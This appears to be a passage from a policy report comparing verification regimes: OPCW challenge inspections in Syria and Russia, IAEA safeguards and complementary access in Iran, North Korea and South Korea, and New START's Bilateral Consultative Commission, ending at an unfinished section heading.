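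Fear of giving offence is a less convincing explanation. A challenge inspection is an accusation of sorts, and in a 2011 OPCW exercise film quoted by Greengarden, a speaker predicts that the inspected state will be "very offended". But the United States had already accused Iran in public, and Cuba had accused the United States of violations at Guantanamo Bay, yet neither accuser requested an inspection. The fear probably matters more between governments on good terms, and they can ask questions privately, which worked well for the UK.

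The Syrian case is harder to explain. On 7 April 2018, a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, killing about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons, and fired 76 missiles at the Barzah research centre near Damascus alone. The strikes revealed which sites they suspected, so a wish to keep that secret can hardly explain why they didn't request a challenge inspection. They might still have wanted to protect the source of their suspicion. Greengarden thinks the many videos of chemical attacks would have supplied enough public evidence, but a video of an attack in Douma doesn't show what scientists were making in Barzah.

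The chance that inspectors might find nothing was probably a bigger obstacle. OPCW inspectors had already visited Barzah twice under a Council decision of November 2016. They found no chemicals from the treaty's control lists in their samples and saw nothing inconsistent with Syria's obligations. The second visit came five months before the missile strike. A third negative result would have been awkward for governments that were sure of their intelligence.

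Greengarden doubts that the earlier visits were thorough. Syria had more than five weeks between the first notice and the first visit, partly because it asked for a postponement on security grounds, and the inspectors did not see every area. A challenge inspection would have been faster and included monitoring of the exits. The treaty does not prevent a government from asking again after an inspection finds nothing, but each such result would make the next request harder to defend.

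Later events suggest the clean results deserved some scepticism. In November 2018 inspectors at Barzah detected a chemical from the second of the treaty's three control lists. Syria had still not provided the information they wanted about it in July 2023, according to the United Nations' *Syria's Chemical Weapons Declaration Still Inaccurate, Unfinished*. This doesn't prove that there were weapons at Barzah when the missiles hit.

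A host also has time to remove evidence. For up to 36 hours after the team lands, the host may be the only one recording traffic out of the site. According to Tucker, the OPCW considered this procedure "utterly lacking in credibility". Once inspectors reach the site, they are still not allowed to search people or private cars as they leave. During one trial inspection at a chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at once when the shift changed, so the inspectors concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums.

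How much this matters depends on the violation. Documents can be driven away, but a production line for nerve agent is much harder to move, and its residues are hard to clean up. Investigators found traces of sarin and mustard gas in a Kurdish village in Iraq more than four years after Iraqi aircraft bombed it. Chlorine, the suspected agent in Douma, disperses quickly. It also has ordinary industrial uses, so finding a stock would prove little unless inspectors could link it to an attack.

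The procedure suits the accusations against Russia even less well, mainly because it is hard to know which place to inspect. Enough nerve agent to poison one person would presumably fit in a coat pocket. In Ukraine, the dispute is about the use of tear gas on the battlefield. Police forces may lawfully own tear gas, so finding a warehouse full of it in Russia would not show who had used it at the front. The Council would be unlikely to block a request, because Russia has no seat on it and Russia's opponents would need very few allies to let the inspection go ahead.

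### The softer routes

Governments have mostly asked the OPCW for kinds of help other than challenge inspections. A state that suspects an attack on its own territory can request a technical assistance visit, in which experts collect samples or check the state's own results. The visit doesn't need the suspected state's permission if the evidence is outside that state. The OPCW has carried out special missions in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Its staff still have to wait for a request, because they cannot start an investigation themselves, as the Director-General told the Council (OPCW, 2025).

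Laboratory evidence supports Ukraine's latest report through this route. The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* reports that OPCW-approved laboratories confirmed the tear gas CS in samples from a trench that Ukraine said a Russian drone had attacked in September 2024. In November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union called for the OPCW to identify those responsible. Britain made the same request in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Identifying the perpetrator is closer to what these governments want than a challenge inspection, which is an 84-hour visit to a site.

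In Syria, the members created several substitutes for challenge inspections. A declaration assessment team questioned officials about gaps in the list of weapons that Syria had submitted in 2013. From 2014, a fact-finding mission examined reported attacks, but it had no mandate to say who was responsible. Explosives and a hostile crowd delayed its visit to Douma until almost a week after it arrived in the country. A challenge inspection team would have faced the same dangers. The mission eventually concluded that the attackers in Douma had used a chemical containing reactive chlorine. Its findings did not always support the accusers. In 2023, it found no reasonable grounds to conclude that anyone had used toxic chemicals in two incidents at Kharbit Massasneh.

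These methods depended heavily on Syrian cooperation. By July 2023 the OPCW could not arrange another round of talks about the declaration. After 11 years of work, 19 of the 26 issues its experts had raised were still open, according to the United Nations' *International Support Key to Fully Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*.

After President Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities gave inspectors unrestricted access and, according to OPCW (2026), accepted for the first time the mandate of the team that identifies perpetrators. They have also handed over more than 100,000 documents. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that more than 100 sites may have played a part in the programme, in addition to the 26 that Syria had declared.

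An important lead came in August 2025, when the old regime's weapons experts told the OPCW about a location with undeclared items. The site was too dangerous to visit immediately, so the OPCW advised the Syrian authorities to secure the items where they were. The visit went ahead after Syria supplied the necessary security information in January 2026, according to OPCW (2026). Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that in May inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of munitions that Assad had hidden from them. Syria destroyed 42 munitions in August, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office.

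A challenge inspection might have found these weapons years earlier, but only if someone had known where to send the inspectors. The right to inspect any site is much less useful without that knowledge, which in Syria came largely from people who had worked for the regime. A Syrian refusal could also have been useful, because it would have been a clear breach of the treaty that could be proven without laboratory analysis.

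### A decayed right or a quiet deterrent

By 2002, some people worried that the procedure would lose its credibility if nobody used it. Tucker, in a passage Greengarden quotes, warned that the longer it went unused, "the more politically charged the process will become", and that the requesting state would face a heavier burden of proof. The record since then fits this view quite well. Even governments willing to bomb Syria did not request an inspection, and members have gained more practice with the alternatives in every new crisis.

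Others argue that challenge inspections can deter violations without being used. John Bolton, then a senior US arms control official, told a disarmament conference in 2002 that they served both to discourage violators and to establish facts. A government thinking of building a secret plant has to consider that inspectors might arrive within days. The possibility may also make private questions more effective, as the UK hinted when it kept a challenge inspection in reserve. The deterrent effect is very difficult to test because a plant that was never built leaves no evidence, but the threat did not deter Syria.

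The threat of a challenge inspection also deters violations only if the OPCW is ready to carry one out. Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, the UK and the United States had all held trial inspections by 2002, but with teams of only about ten people, a third of the number in the Erehwon scenario. The OPCW still trains for challenge inspections, and in May 2025, 13 inspectors practised sampling and handling evidence with live chemical agents in Slovakia. But the exercises it lists for that year do not include a rehearsal of an entire challenge inspection, from the request through the perimeter talks to the report.

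Members have also left some basic arrangements undone. At the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 had not designated a point of entry, and 107 had supplied no information on radio frequencies for inspectors. Another 20 had given either no visa information or none that applied to OPCW inspectors. A hostile government could use such gaps to delay a team without formally refusing it. The OPCW also has no aircraft of its own. Its normal seven-year limit on service makes it hard to keep experienced inspectors, although it can now rehire former ones.

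Money is the more immediate problem. According to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual $91 million budget in November 2026, and the Director-General told staff that operational activities would pause in December. Part X allows a government to ask the Director-General, before it submits a request, whether the inspectors can act immediately, and for now it would be wise to do so.

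## How the IAEA moves from a question to access and to its Board

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can act without one government accusing another. Its inspectors compare what a state has declared with what they see and measure, ask about anything that doesn't fit, and in most countries can visit the location in question at a day's notice. They have done this for more than twenty years, while challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention have gone unused. The later steps, which go through the agency's 35-member Board of Governors to the UN Security Council, have been much slower and far more disputed.

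### Discrepancies, anomalies and questions

The IAEA calls its checks safeguards, and its Safeguards Glossary (IAEA, 2022) has separate terms for findings of different seriousness. The broadest term, "safeguards implementation issue", covers anything that comes up during the work and needs clarification or follow-up. Staff assess each issue to decide whether it might be an anomaly.

A discrepancy is a mismatch within a plant operator's records, between those records and the state's reports, or between the paperwork and the evidence from inspectors, seals or cameras. The cause may be innocent, such as a clerk entering a shipment twice. If nobody can find an innocent cause, the agency may conclude that declared nuclear material is missing.

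In IAEA usage, an anomaly is more serious than a mismatch. It is an unusual condition that might result from the diversion of nuclear material or the misuse of safeguarded items, or that keeps the agency from reaching a conclusion about a state. Examples include refused access, an unreported change to a plant's design, a large gap in an inventory and signs of tampering with the agency's equipment. By this standard, an AI chip's failure to send valid attestations would be only a discrepancy until someone found signs of tampering, such as tool marks on its casing.

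The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the agency more information and wider access than the basic safeguards agreement, uses the terms "question" and "inconsistency". A question is a doubt about whether a state's declaration is correct and complete, and an inconsistency is something that conflicts with the declaration. The glossary has no entry for either term, but it lists a question or inconsistency that remains unresolved after follow-up as a possible anomaly. A small doubt can therefore become serious merely because the state won't help resolve it, even without new evidence of diversion.

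Some of these judgements are statistical. A plant that handles uranium or plutonium as powder or liquid never finds exactly what its books predict, because every weighing and chemical analysis has some error. The model safeguards agreement, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), calls the gap material unaccounted for (MUF) and defines it as the book inventory minus the physical inventory. In simplified form:

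MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

Suppose a plutonium plant starts the year with 500 kg, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left, but the operator measures only 597 kg. If the balance as a whole has a standard error of 4 kg, the 3 kg shortfall means little. Measurement error alone would produce one at least that large in over a fifth of such balances. If the standard error is 1 kg, that would happen about once in 740 balances, and inspectors should want an explanation.

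This uncertainty can conceal theft. In what the IAEA calls diversion into MUF, someone removes material, lets the books show the loss and hopes it passes for measurement error. If inspectors react only to shortfalls of more than three standard errors, and the standard error is 4 kg, they would notice the theft of 8 kg of plutonium, roughly what the IAEA assumes a first bomb would need, only about 16% of the time. With a standard error of 1 kg, they would notice it almost every time. An operator can also make the shortfall look smaller with false entries for waste or processing losses if nobody verifies them. Most changes to a procedure reduce either false alarms or missed violations but increase the other, while better measurement can reduce both.

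### The chance to explain

The agency normally begins with a letter asking for an amplification, which is additional information, or a clarification, which resolves a question about information the state has already given. Under the model arrangements quoted in the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), the state has 30 days to reply. If the state believes it may have lost a significant amount of nuclear material, it must send a special report within 72 hours and answer any follow-up questions immediately.

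The Additional Protocol was a response to the discovery, after the 1991 Gulf War, of a secret weapons programme in Iraq that earlier inspections had missed because they concentrated on declared material. An IAEA committee held the main negotiations in 1996 and 1997 (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*), and the Board approved the model text in 1997. Around 140 states now have a protocol in force.

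Under Article 4.d of the protocol, if the agency has a question or finds an inconsistency, it must give the state an opportunity to clarify the matter and help resolve it. The agency must normally do this before it requests access. It may request access first if it considers that a delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, for example because someone might repaint a room or remove a machine. Even then, it may not draw any conclusion about the question until the state has had a chance to explain.

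Article 4.d is a good solution to a problem that affects every tiered procedure. It lets the agency inspect early, because evidence can disappear quickly, and judge later, because early evidence is easy to misread. The agency's staff decide whether a case is urgent without a Board vote, so a suspected state's allies on the Board cannot delay the visit.

The state gets an opportunity to explain, but if it doesn't answer, or its answer is inadequate, the agency can still request access and eventually draw its own conclusion. Article 4.d doesn't say how long the agency must wait. The 30-day limit for clarifications is a reasonable guide when the answer is in existing records, but it would also give a state ample time to remove evidence from a laboratory.

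### Access at a day's notice

The protocol allows visits beyond routine inspections, which it terms complementary access, for three purposes. Only one of these purposes requires a prior question or inconsistency.

| Purpose | Where inspectors may go | Does the agency need a question? | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| To check that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity | Any place on a declared nuclear site | No | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals |
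| The same | Uranium mines and places with certain raw, exempted or waste material | No | Look around, count and measure material, take samples, examine records about it |
| To resolve a question or inconsistency | Other declared places, such as research laboratories and equipment factories | Yes | Look around, take samples, measure radiation, examine production and shipping records |
| The same | Any other place the agency specifies | Yes | Take environmental samples, then look around and measure radiation if the samples don't settle the matter |
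| To confirm that a facility is out of use | Decommissioned facilities | No | The same as on a declared site |

The agency must give at least 24 hours' notice in writing, with its reasons and the activities it plans. During a routine inspection or a check of the plant's design, inspectors need to give only two hours' notice to see another building on the site, or less in exceptional circumstances. The state may send officials along if they don't delay the inspectors. By comparison, the host of a challenge inspection can keep the team out for up to 108 hours after it lands.

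At places the state hasn't declared, inspectors have to begin with environmental samples, typically by wiping surfaces with clean cotton cloth. Laboratories can analyse individual particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The mix of isotopes in a uranium particle shows whether somebody has enriched it, and the particle's shape and impurities can give further clues. Sampling is fairly unintrusive because inspectors learn little about a factory's commercial secrets from wiping its surfaces.

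Such sensitive tests can also create false suspicions. Inspectors may carry particles from the last plant they visited, so the team wipes its own hands and clothes before entering and keeps that sample for comparison. One member handles the cloth while an assistant touches everything else. These precautions don't help if the particles arrived on second-hand equipment. Inspectors found highly enriched uranium on Iranian centrifuge parts in 2003, and the agency eventually concluded that most of it had probably come with components from Pakistan, not from secret enrichment in Iran. Iran had, however, also kept the purchases secret.

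If a state can't provide access to a location outside a nuclear site, it must make every reasonable effort to meet the agency's needs by other means, such as samples from a neighbouring location. It can also ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, safety, physical security or information that would help someone build a weapon. One example in the IAEA's guidance is a route through a building that avoids dangerous areas but still lets inspectors understand what the building is for. As under the chemical convention, these arrangements must still allow inspectors to settle the question.

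Inspectors have few ways to keep a situation unchanged while they resolve a question. On a declared site they can apply seals, which preserve evidence without accusing anyone, but they can't order a plant to stop. Under the agency's older safeguards rules, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the agency can ask a state to halt the construction or operation of a nuclear facility only if the Board explicitly decides to allow it. The later model agreement also forbids the agency to delay a shipment of nuclear material to verify it.

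After a visit, the agency must tell the state within 60 days what its inspectors did. It must report the result of any question or inconsistency within 30 days of establishing that result, and it sends its overall conclusions once a year. Because the 30-day limit starts only when the agency has an answer, an innocent state could wait through months of laboratory work with no deadline for that answer.

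### Why these visits cause less offence

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Most were inspections and checks of plant design. Complementary accesses are much rarer, probably on the order of a hundred a year, which would still be about two a week.

The agency can make many of these visits without suspecting a violation. If 90 visits in a year were selective checks and ten followed up a question, a government that heard about one of them would have little reason to assume that it reflected suspicion. The requests also come from an international staff rather than a rival government, and the agency has to protect the confidential information it collects. Operators and inspectors get regular practice, so a visit is less likely to go wrong over practical details such as who has the key. Routine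 use matters in other regimes as well.

The protection isn't complete, because the protocol forbids the agency to verify declarations "mechanistically or systematically". The agency therefore can't visit every building in the country to hide which ones it suspects. Outside declared nuclear sites, it can ask for access only if it has a question or has found an inconsistency, except at mines, certain material stores and closed facilities. A request to visit an undeclared warehouse therefore shows that the agency has doubts, however it words the request.

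### Special inspections in Romania and North Korea

The basic safeguards agreement provided for special inspections, a stronger-sounding tool, long before the protocol. The agency can ask for one to check a special report, or if it considers the information it has from the state inadequate, including the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections. A special inspection may involve more visits than usual, places outside the normal access rules, or both.

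The state and the agency must first consult, however, and additional access needs the state's agreement. If they disagree, the state can take the dispute to the Board or to arbitration. If the Board decides that an action by the state is essential and urgent, it can call on the state to act without delay, even while the dispute is going on.

The IAEA carried out a special inspection in Romania in 1992 at the government's request. The new government wanted to clear up what had happened under the fallen dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, and the agency learned that Romanian scientists had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. The Board treated this as non-compliance but reported it to the Security Council for information only, and nobody proposed punishing the government that had revealed it.

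North Korea was a much harder case. It had declared that it separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single experiment in 1990. The agency's samples suggested that it had done so several times and might therefore have more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite pictures also suggested that two undeclared sites at Yongbyon contained waste from the process. On 9 February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both sites.

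North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unrelated to its nuclear programme. The Board backed Blix's request on 25 February, and on 12 March North Korea announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June and made a deal with the United States in 1994 that postponed the inspection, which never took place. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

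The agency's request turned out to be well founded, and the referral followed only 51 days later. But the agency had no means of making North Korea grant access, and the Security Council did not provide any. According to the IAEA's guidance, special inspections "have not often been carried out". After 1993, a request for one probably looked too much like the first stage of a referral. Complementary access let the agency ask for many of the same things with much less confrontation, at least in states that had accepted the protocol.

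### From the Board to the Security Council

The Board usually starts by adopting a resolution that calls on a state to cooperate, and it may adopt several before it goes further. Under the agency's Statute, if the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to remedy it and must report it to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Board can also cut off the agency's assistance or suspend a persistent violator's membership rights.

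Under a separate provision of the basic safeguards agreement, the Board may also report to the Security Council if it finds that the agency can't verify that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. The Board doesn't have to prove diversion, which matters when a state has refused the access that would settle the question.

Most of these decisions need only a majority of the members who vote yes or no. Because abstentions don't count, a group of governments can pass a decision while many others stay neutral. This makes it easier to act than in bodies that require a large majority of all their members, but it also means the suspected state can point to the many governments that did not support the decision.

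### Iran's undeclared locations

Since 2019, Iran's case has gone through questions, access, Board resolutions, a non-compliance finding and a referral. In 2018, Israel revealed documents from an Iranian nuclear archive and pointed to a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran. In 2019, the agency took samples there and asked Iran about possible undeclared nuclear material and activities, citing both the basic safeguards agreement and Article 4.d. According to the IAEA (2025), it also gave Iran the detailed information behind its questions.

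In January 2020 the agency requested complementary access to two more places, at Varamin and near Marivan. Iran refused, arguing that it had no duty to answer allegations about the past that rested on material from its enemies. The agency does accept information from other states after reviewing it, but Iran's objection deserves some weight, because a hostile intelligence service could mix forgeries with genuine documents and the accused government has little chance to test the source. Taking samples at the site is a sensible response, because the results don't depend on whether the documents are genuine.

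The Board called on Iran to cooperate in June 2020. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, reached an agreement in Tehran that August, and inspectors visited both places by the end of September. Access should have taken a day but took about eight months. Even so, the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at Varamin and Marivan, as it had at Turquzabad. But a long delay can make access useless. Iran had razed a fourth location, Lavisan-Shian, in 2003 and 2004, long before these questions arose, and the agency saw no value in a visit.

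The agency now needed to know how the particles had got there. Iran offered several explanations, including sabotage by outsiders. In 2023 the agency accepted that the particles at Marivan had a possible innocent explanation and stopped treating them as an open issue, but it did not find Iran's explanations for Varamin and Turquzabad credible. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, so the agency could no longer use complementary access. In November 2022 the Board used the "essential and urgent" provision to demand answers without delay, but two years later it still didn't have satisfactory ones.

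The Board then asked for a comprehensive assessment, due by spring 2025. The resulting report, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), concluded that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material in a structured programme that ran until the early 2000s. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Anews' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks* (2026) summarises the basis as Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities at several locations. The Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb. Its decision came about six years after the first questions, and much of the non-compliance was Iran's failure to answer them properly.

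Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day. According to a later IAEA report, the attacks lasted from 13 to 24 June, and the United States struck three facilities on 22 June. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. By 19 November the IAEA had regained access to almost all the undamaged facilities, but it hadn't verified anything at the bombed ones or received Iran's report on them and the material they held (IAEA 2025).

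This left the agency with a much larger question than it had started with. By its earlier estimate, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for about ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. According to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*, the agency reported in June 2026 that it couldn't say what the stockpile's size or location was. The uranium might be under rubble, or Iran might have moved it, and without access the agency can't tell which.

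The Board demanded information from Iran in November 2025 and again on 10 June 2026, the second time by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. On 9 September 2026 it voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (24 Chasa, *За първи път от 20 години МААЕ докладва Иран на ООН*). The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger opposed the report (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

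Nearly 15 months passed between the finding and the referral, although the Statute seems to make referral automatic. The Board had separated them once before, finding Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reporting it to the Council in February 2006. Using the finding as a final warning gives diplomacy more time and leaves the state with something to lose. In 2025, however, the war began before anyone could see whether the warning would work.

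The referral may not achieve much either. After the 2006 report, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused. This time Russia and China have joined Iran in condemning the decision, and each can veto a new resolution. The Arms Control Association therefore thinks the Council is unlikely to act. Iran's president said on 24 September that his country was willing to accept verification, but only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. The association reported in October that talks with the United States were still stalled, despite indirect contacts in New York on 21 September.

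Iran also argues that inspectors can't safely enter bombed buildings. It is reasonable to delay some visits for this reason, because somebody would first have to check for unexploded munitions and contamination. But the danger is a poor reason to withhold a report, since Iran could say what was in the buildings before the attacks and whether it has moved anything since without an inspector going near them.

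### South Korea and the charge of politics

South Korea's case took about three months. Its Additional Protocol came into force in February 2004, and that August, around the time its first declaration was due, it told the agency about several undeclared experiments. In 2000, scientists had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium to an average of about 10%, with some of the material reaching 77%. Other scientists had separated roughly 0.7 grams of plutonium in 1982.

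The disclosure was only partly spontaneous. The agency had already asked about traces of plutonium in earlier samples. Before the protocol took effect, South Korean officials had also turned down requests to visit the laser laboratory. But after the government admitted the experiments, it let inspectors in, answered their questions and provided corrected reports. Summing up the Board's discussion on 26 November 2004, the chair called the failure to report the experiments a matter of serious concern, but also noted the small quantities and South Korea's cooperation. The Board did not find South Korea in non-compliance or report the case to the Security Council. By 2008 the agency had concluded that all of South Korea's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

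Critics see this as favouritism towards an American ally. South Korean scientists had enriched uranium to a higher level than the 60% that Iran later reached, and they had separated plutonium, the other route to a bomb. The Board did not dispute that South Korea had broken its reporting obligations. After the referral of September 2026, Iran, Russia and China complained in a joint statement that the decision "risks politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". The Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections* reports a letter in which Iran's foreign minister recalled that the attacks had followed the June 2025 resolution within a day and suggested that the agency was providing political cover for them.

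The Board's defenders can answer that the two governments behaved very differently. South Korea explained its experiments and let the agency check the explanation within months, while Iran delayed access, changed its explanations and eventually withdrew from the protocol. South Korea's enriched uranium also weighed about 0.2 grams, while Iran's most highly enriched stock weighed 440.9 kg. The Board had been discussing Iran's undeclared locations for five years before the attacks, so the war hardly explains why it took up the case. The short gap between the Board's finding and the attacks still did harm, because other governments may now fear that a finding will be used to justify a strike.

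Comparing South Korea only with Iran makes the defence look easier than it is. The Board has also dealt with other states that confessed.

| Case | What the state had not declared | How it came to light | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania, 1992 | About 0.1 g of separated plutonium | A new government asked for an inspection | Found non-compliance and informed the Security Council |
| North Korea, 1993 | Probably more plutonium than it had admitted | The agency's samples and American satellite pictures | Found non-compliance and referred the case |
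| Libya, 2004 | A secret nuclear weapons programme | Libya announced it and gave it up | Found non-compliance, praised Libya and informed the Security Council |
| South Korea, 2004 | About 0.7 g of plutonium and 0.2 g of enriched uranium | South Korea disclosed it after earlier questions | Expressed serious concern, with no finding |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Nuclear material and activities at several locations | Israeli documents and the agency's samples | Found non-compliance and referred the case 15 months later |

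Romania had separated less plutonium than South Korea and had been at least as cooperative, yet the Board found it in non-compliance. Small quantities and cooperation are good reasons not to punish a state, but they don't explain why the Board made no finding against South Korea in 2004. The Statute has no exception for small violations. Politics probably played a part, along with a more defensible worry that a report to the Security Council would look like punishment for honesty.

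The Board could have followed the Romanian example by recording that South Korea had broken its agreement and had already corrected the violation, and then informing the Council without asking it to act. That would have slightly embarrassed South Korea, but it would also have made it harder for Iran to argue that the Board applies the rules only to governments that Washington dislikes.

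## The US-Russian consultative commissions, from SALT to New START

The United States and Russia policed their nuclear arms treaties themselves, without an agency like the IAEA. Under the later treaties, each country sent its own inspectors to the other's bases. If the inspectors couldn't settle a doubt, the two governments took it to a joint commission, which could make decisions only if both agreed. From the 1970s onwards, these commissions dealt with many technical problems in private. They had little success when a government had deliberately broken a rule, and none once a government refused to meet.

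### One object too many

New START, the last of these treaties, limited the number of warheads actually mounted on missiles. When American inspectors arrived at a Russian missile or submarine base, their hosts had to tell them how many reentry vehicles (the shells that carry warheads down through the atmosphere) were on each deployed missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted the reentry vehicles on it.

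Suppose the hosts have declared four reentry vehicles and the inspectors see five objects, each under a cover. According to the US State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the hosts could cover each object separately as long as the inspectors could still count them, and the inspectors could look at the covers beforehand. The hosts say the fifth object is ballast, which may well be true, and non-nuclear objects did not count towards the limit. The inspectors can check with a neutron detector, because plutonium gives off neutrons and ordinary ballast doesn't.

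If the reading is clear, the matter ends there. If the detector breaks down, or the two teams disagree about the result, the inspection team's leader can record an ambiguity in the inspection report. Depending on the object, inspectors can also ask for photographs or measurements. The report lists what the hosts declared, what the inspectors saw and everything they measured. The hosts can add a clarification, and the two sides try to resolve any ambiguities before the team leaves. Both then sign two originals, in English and Russian, and each side keeps one.

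This procedure settles what the two teams saw, but not whether anybody cheated. Diplomats might still argue months later about what the fifth object was, but Russia could hardly deny that it was there.

The US government would then decide whether to pursue the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, New START's standing body for such questions. Many doubts never needed to reach the commission. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* and the commission's agreements, starting with *Agreement Number 1* (2012), contained separate rules for several kinds of problems.

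| Problem | Response during the visit | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| An inspector or escort broke the rules | The other team could complain, and the offender's side had to prevent a repetition | A statement and a reply in the report |
| A launcher declared empty held a missile | Inspectors could count its reentry vehicles, in addition to those on the missile they had chosen | The result went into the report |
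| A seal on a detector's carrying case was damaged or lost on the journey or at the site | The two team leaders decided whether to use the detector, and either side could ask for another check | None specified |
| Somebody had tampered with a container for storing detectors | The inspectors handed over the evidence from the seal before leaving the country | The commission, or another agreed route |

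The last two problems both involve seals, but it makes sense to treat them differently. A carrying case can lose its seal in the back of a truck, with both teams present to say what happened. Tampering with a stored container is harder to explain innocently, because the equipment may have been in the other country with none of its owners watching.

New START also tried to prevent some ambiguities. Under Article VIII, a country that realised its actions might look suspicious had to take steps to reassure the other. For example, it might explain unusual work at a missile base before a satellite photographed it. An honest government has good reason to do this anyway, but the duty helps its diplomats argue for disclosure when their own military would rather say nothing.

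### The commission's powers

The Bilateral Consultative Commission had to meet at least twice a year unless both governments agreed otherwise, and it normally met in Geneva. Either government could require a session and put any question within the commission's authority on the agenda. The commission could resolve questions about compliance, agree on measures to make the treaty work better, and consider whether the treaty covered a new kind of weapon. Since there were only two parties, each could block any decision.

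The New START commission could also change technical rules without a new round of ratification. In 2015, for instance, the two delegations changed the treaty's Protocol to give themselves 120 days instead of 65 at the start of each year to discuss telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight. They could not have raised the limit of 1,550 warheads in the same way. The Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), a State Department fact sheet, explains that a change affecting substantive rights or obligations would have needed the US Senate's consent. The commission under the earlier START treaty had used similar powers on matters such as how to confirm the size of a missile's first stage and who could meet inspectors at the airport.

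This division of authority is sensible because negotiators can't foresee every broken instrument or awkward deadline, and a treaty that needed the Senate's approval to replace a detector would soon become unworkable. But somebody has to decide which changes count as technical, because a small change to how inspectors count warheads could matter as much as a change to the limit itself.

The eight numbered agreements from 2012 to 2017 are mostly routine. Four concern telemetry, three concern equipment for inspections and one adjusts the dates for exchanging data. The delegations also decided each year how many missile launches to exchange telemetry on, up to five. *Fifth Session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission Under the New START Treaty* (2013) shows the heads of the two delegations signing one such decision in Geneva.

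The commission's talks were confidential, while its written agreements were public unless the two sides decided otherwise. The confidentiality let officials discuss a suspicion without making an accusation, but it also prevents outsiders from calculating the commission's success rate. If Russia complained and later accepted the American explanation, the public would probably never hear about it.

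### How to measure a cover

Agreement Number 5, which the Bilateral Consultative Commission adopted on 28 February 2014, shows how narrow a solution could be. It concerned the cover on the front section of the Trident II, an American submarine-launched missile. The United States had demonstrated the cover to the Russians in February 2005 at its submarine base in Kings Bay, Georgia. Nine years later, the two sides agreed on a way to confirm that the cover on an inspected missile was in the same position as in the demonstration.

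The agreement does not mention a complaint. Russia presumably wanted to be sure that the cover did not hide anything its inspectors had come to count. An argument about whether a cover "looks right" could go on for years, so the delegations replaced it with a measurement:

1. The whole inspection team examines the measuring device and checks that it is equivalent to the one from 2005.
2. The last group of inspectors to view the missile watches the Americans install the device.
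3. The Americans measure the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the missile's third-stage motor, twice.
4. The inspectors read both results and calculate the average.
5. The average must be within 3 cm of a benchmark, which is 23 cm for one type of cover and 24 cm for the other.
6. The results go into the inspection report.

If the benchmark is 23 cm and the two readings are 24 cm and 27 cm, the average is 25.5 cm and the cover passes, even though the second reading alone would have failed. Readings of 26 cm and 28 cm average 27 cm, which is too far from the benchmark to pass. A failed result would give both sides an agreed number to discuss, though it would not prove that the Americans were hiding a warhead.

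The procedure is also fair to the host, because the Americans handle their own missile. The Russians see the device, watch the installation and read the result, so neither side has to trust the other's calculations. The nine-year gap is partly due to the change of treaties. START expired in 2009 and New START entered into force only in 2011, so the delegations were adapting an old arrangement to a new treaty.

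The two sides signed the agreement while Russian troops were seizing Crimea. About a week later, according to NTI, an anonymous Russian defence official threatened to stop inspections, and a White House official replied that tensions over Ukraine should not obstruct the treaty. Inspections continued, and the commission reached two more agreements in 2017. Evidently the two governments could keep the technical work going through a serious crisis if both wanted to.

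### Shelters and a radar

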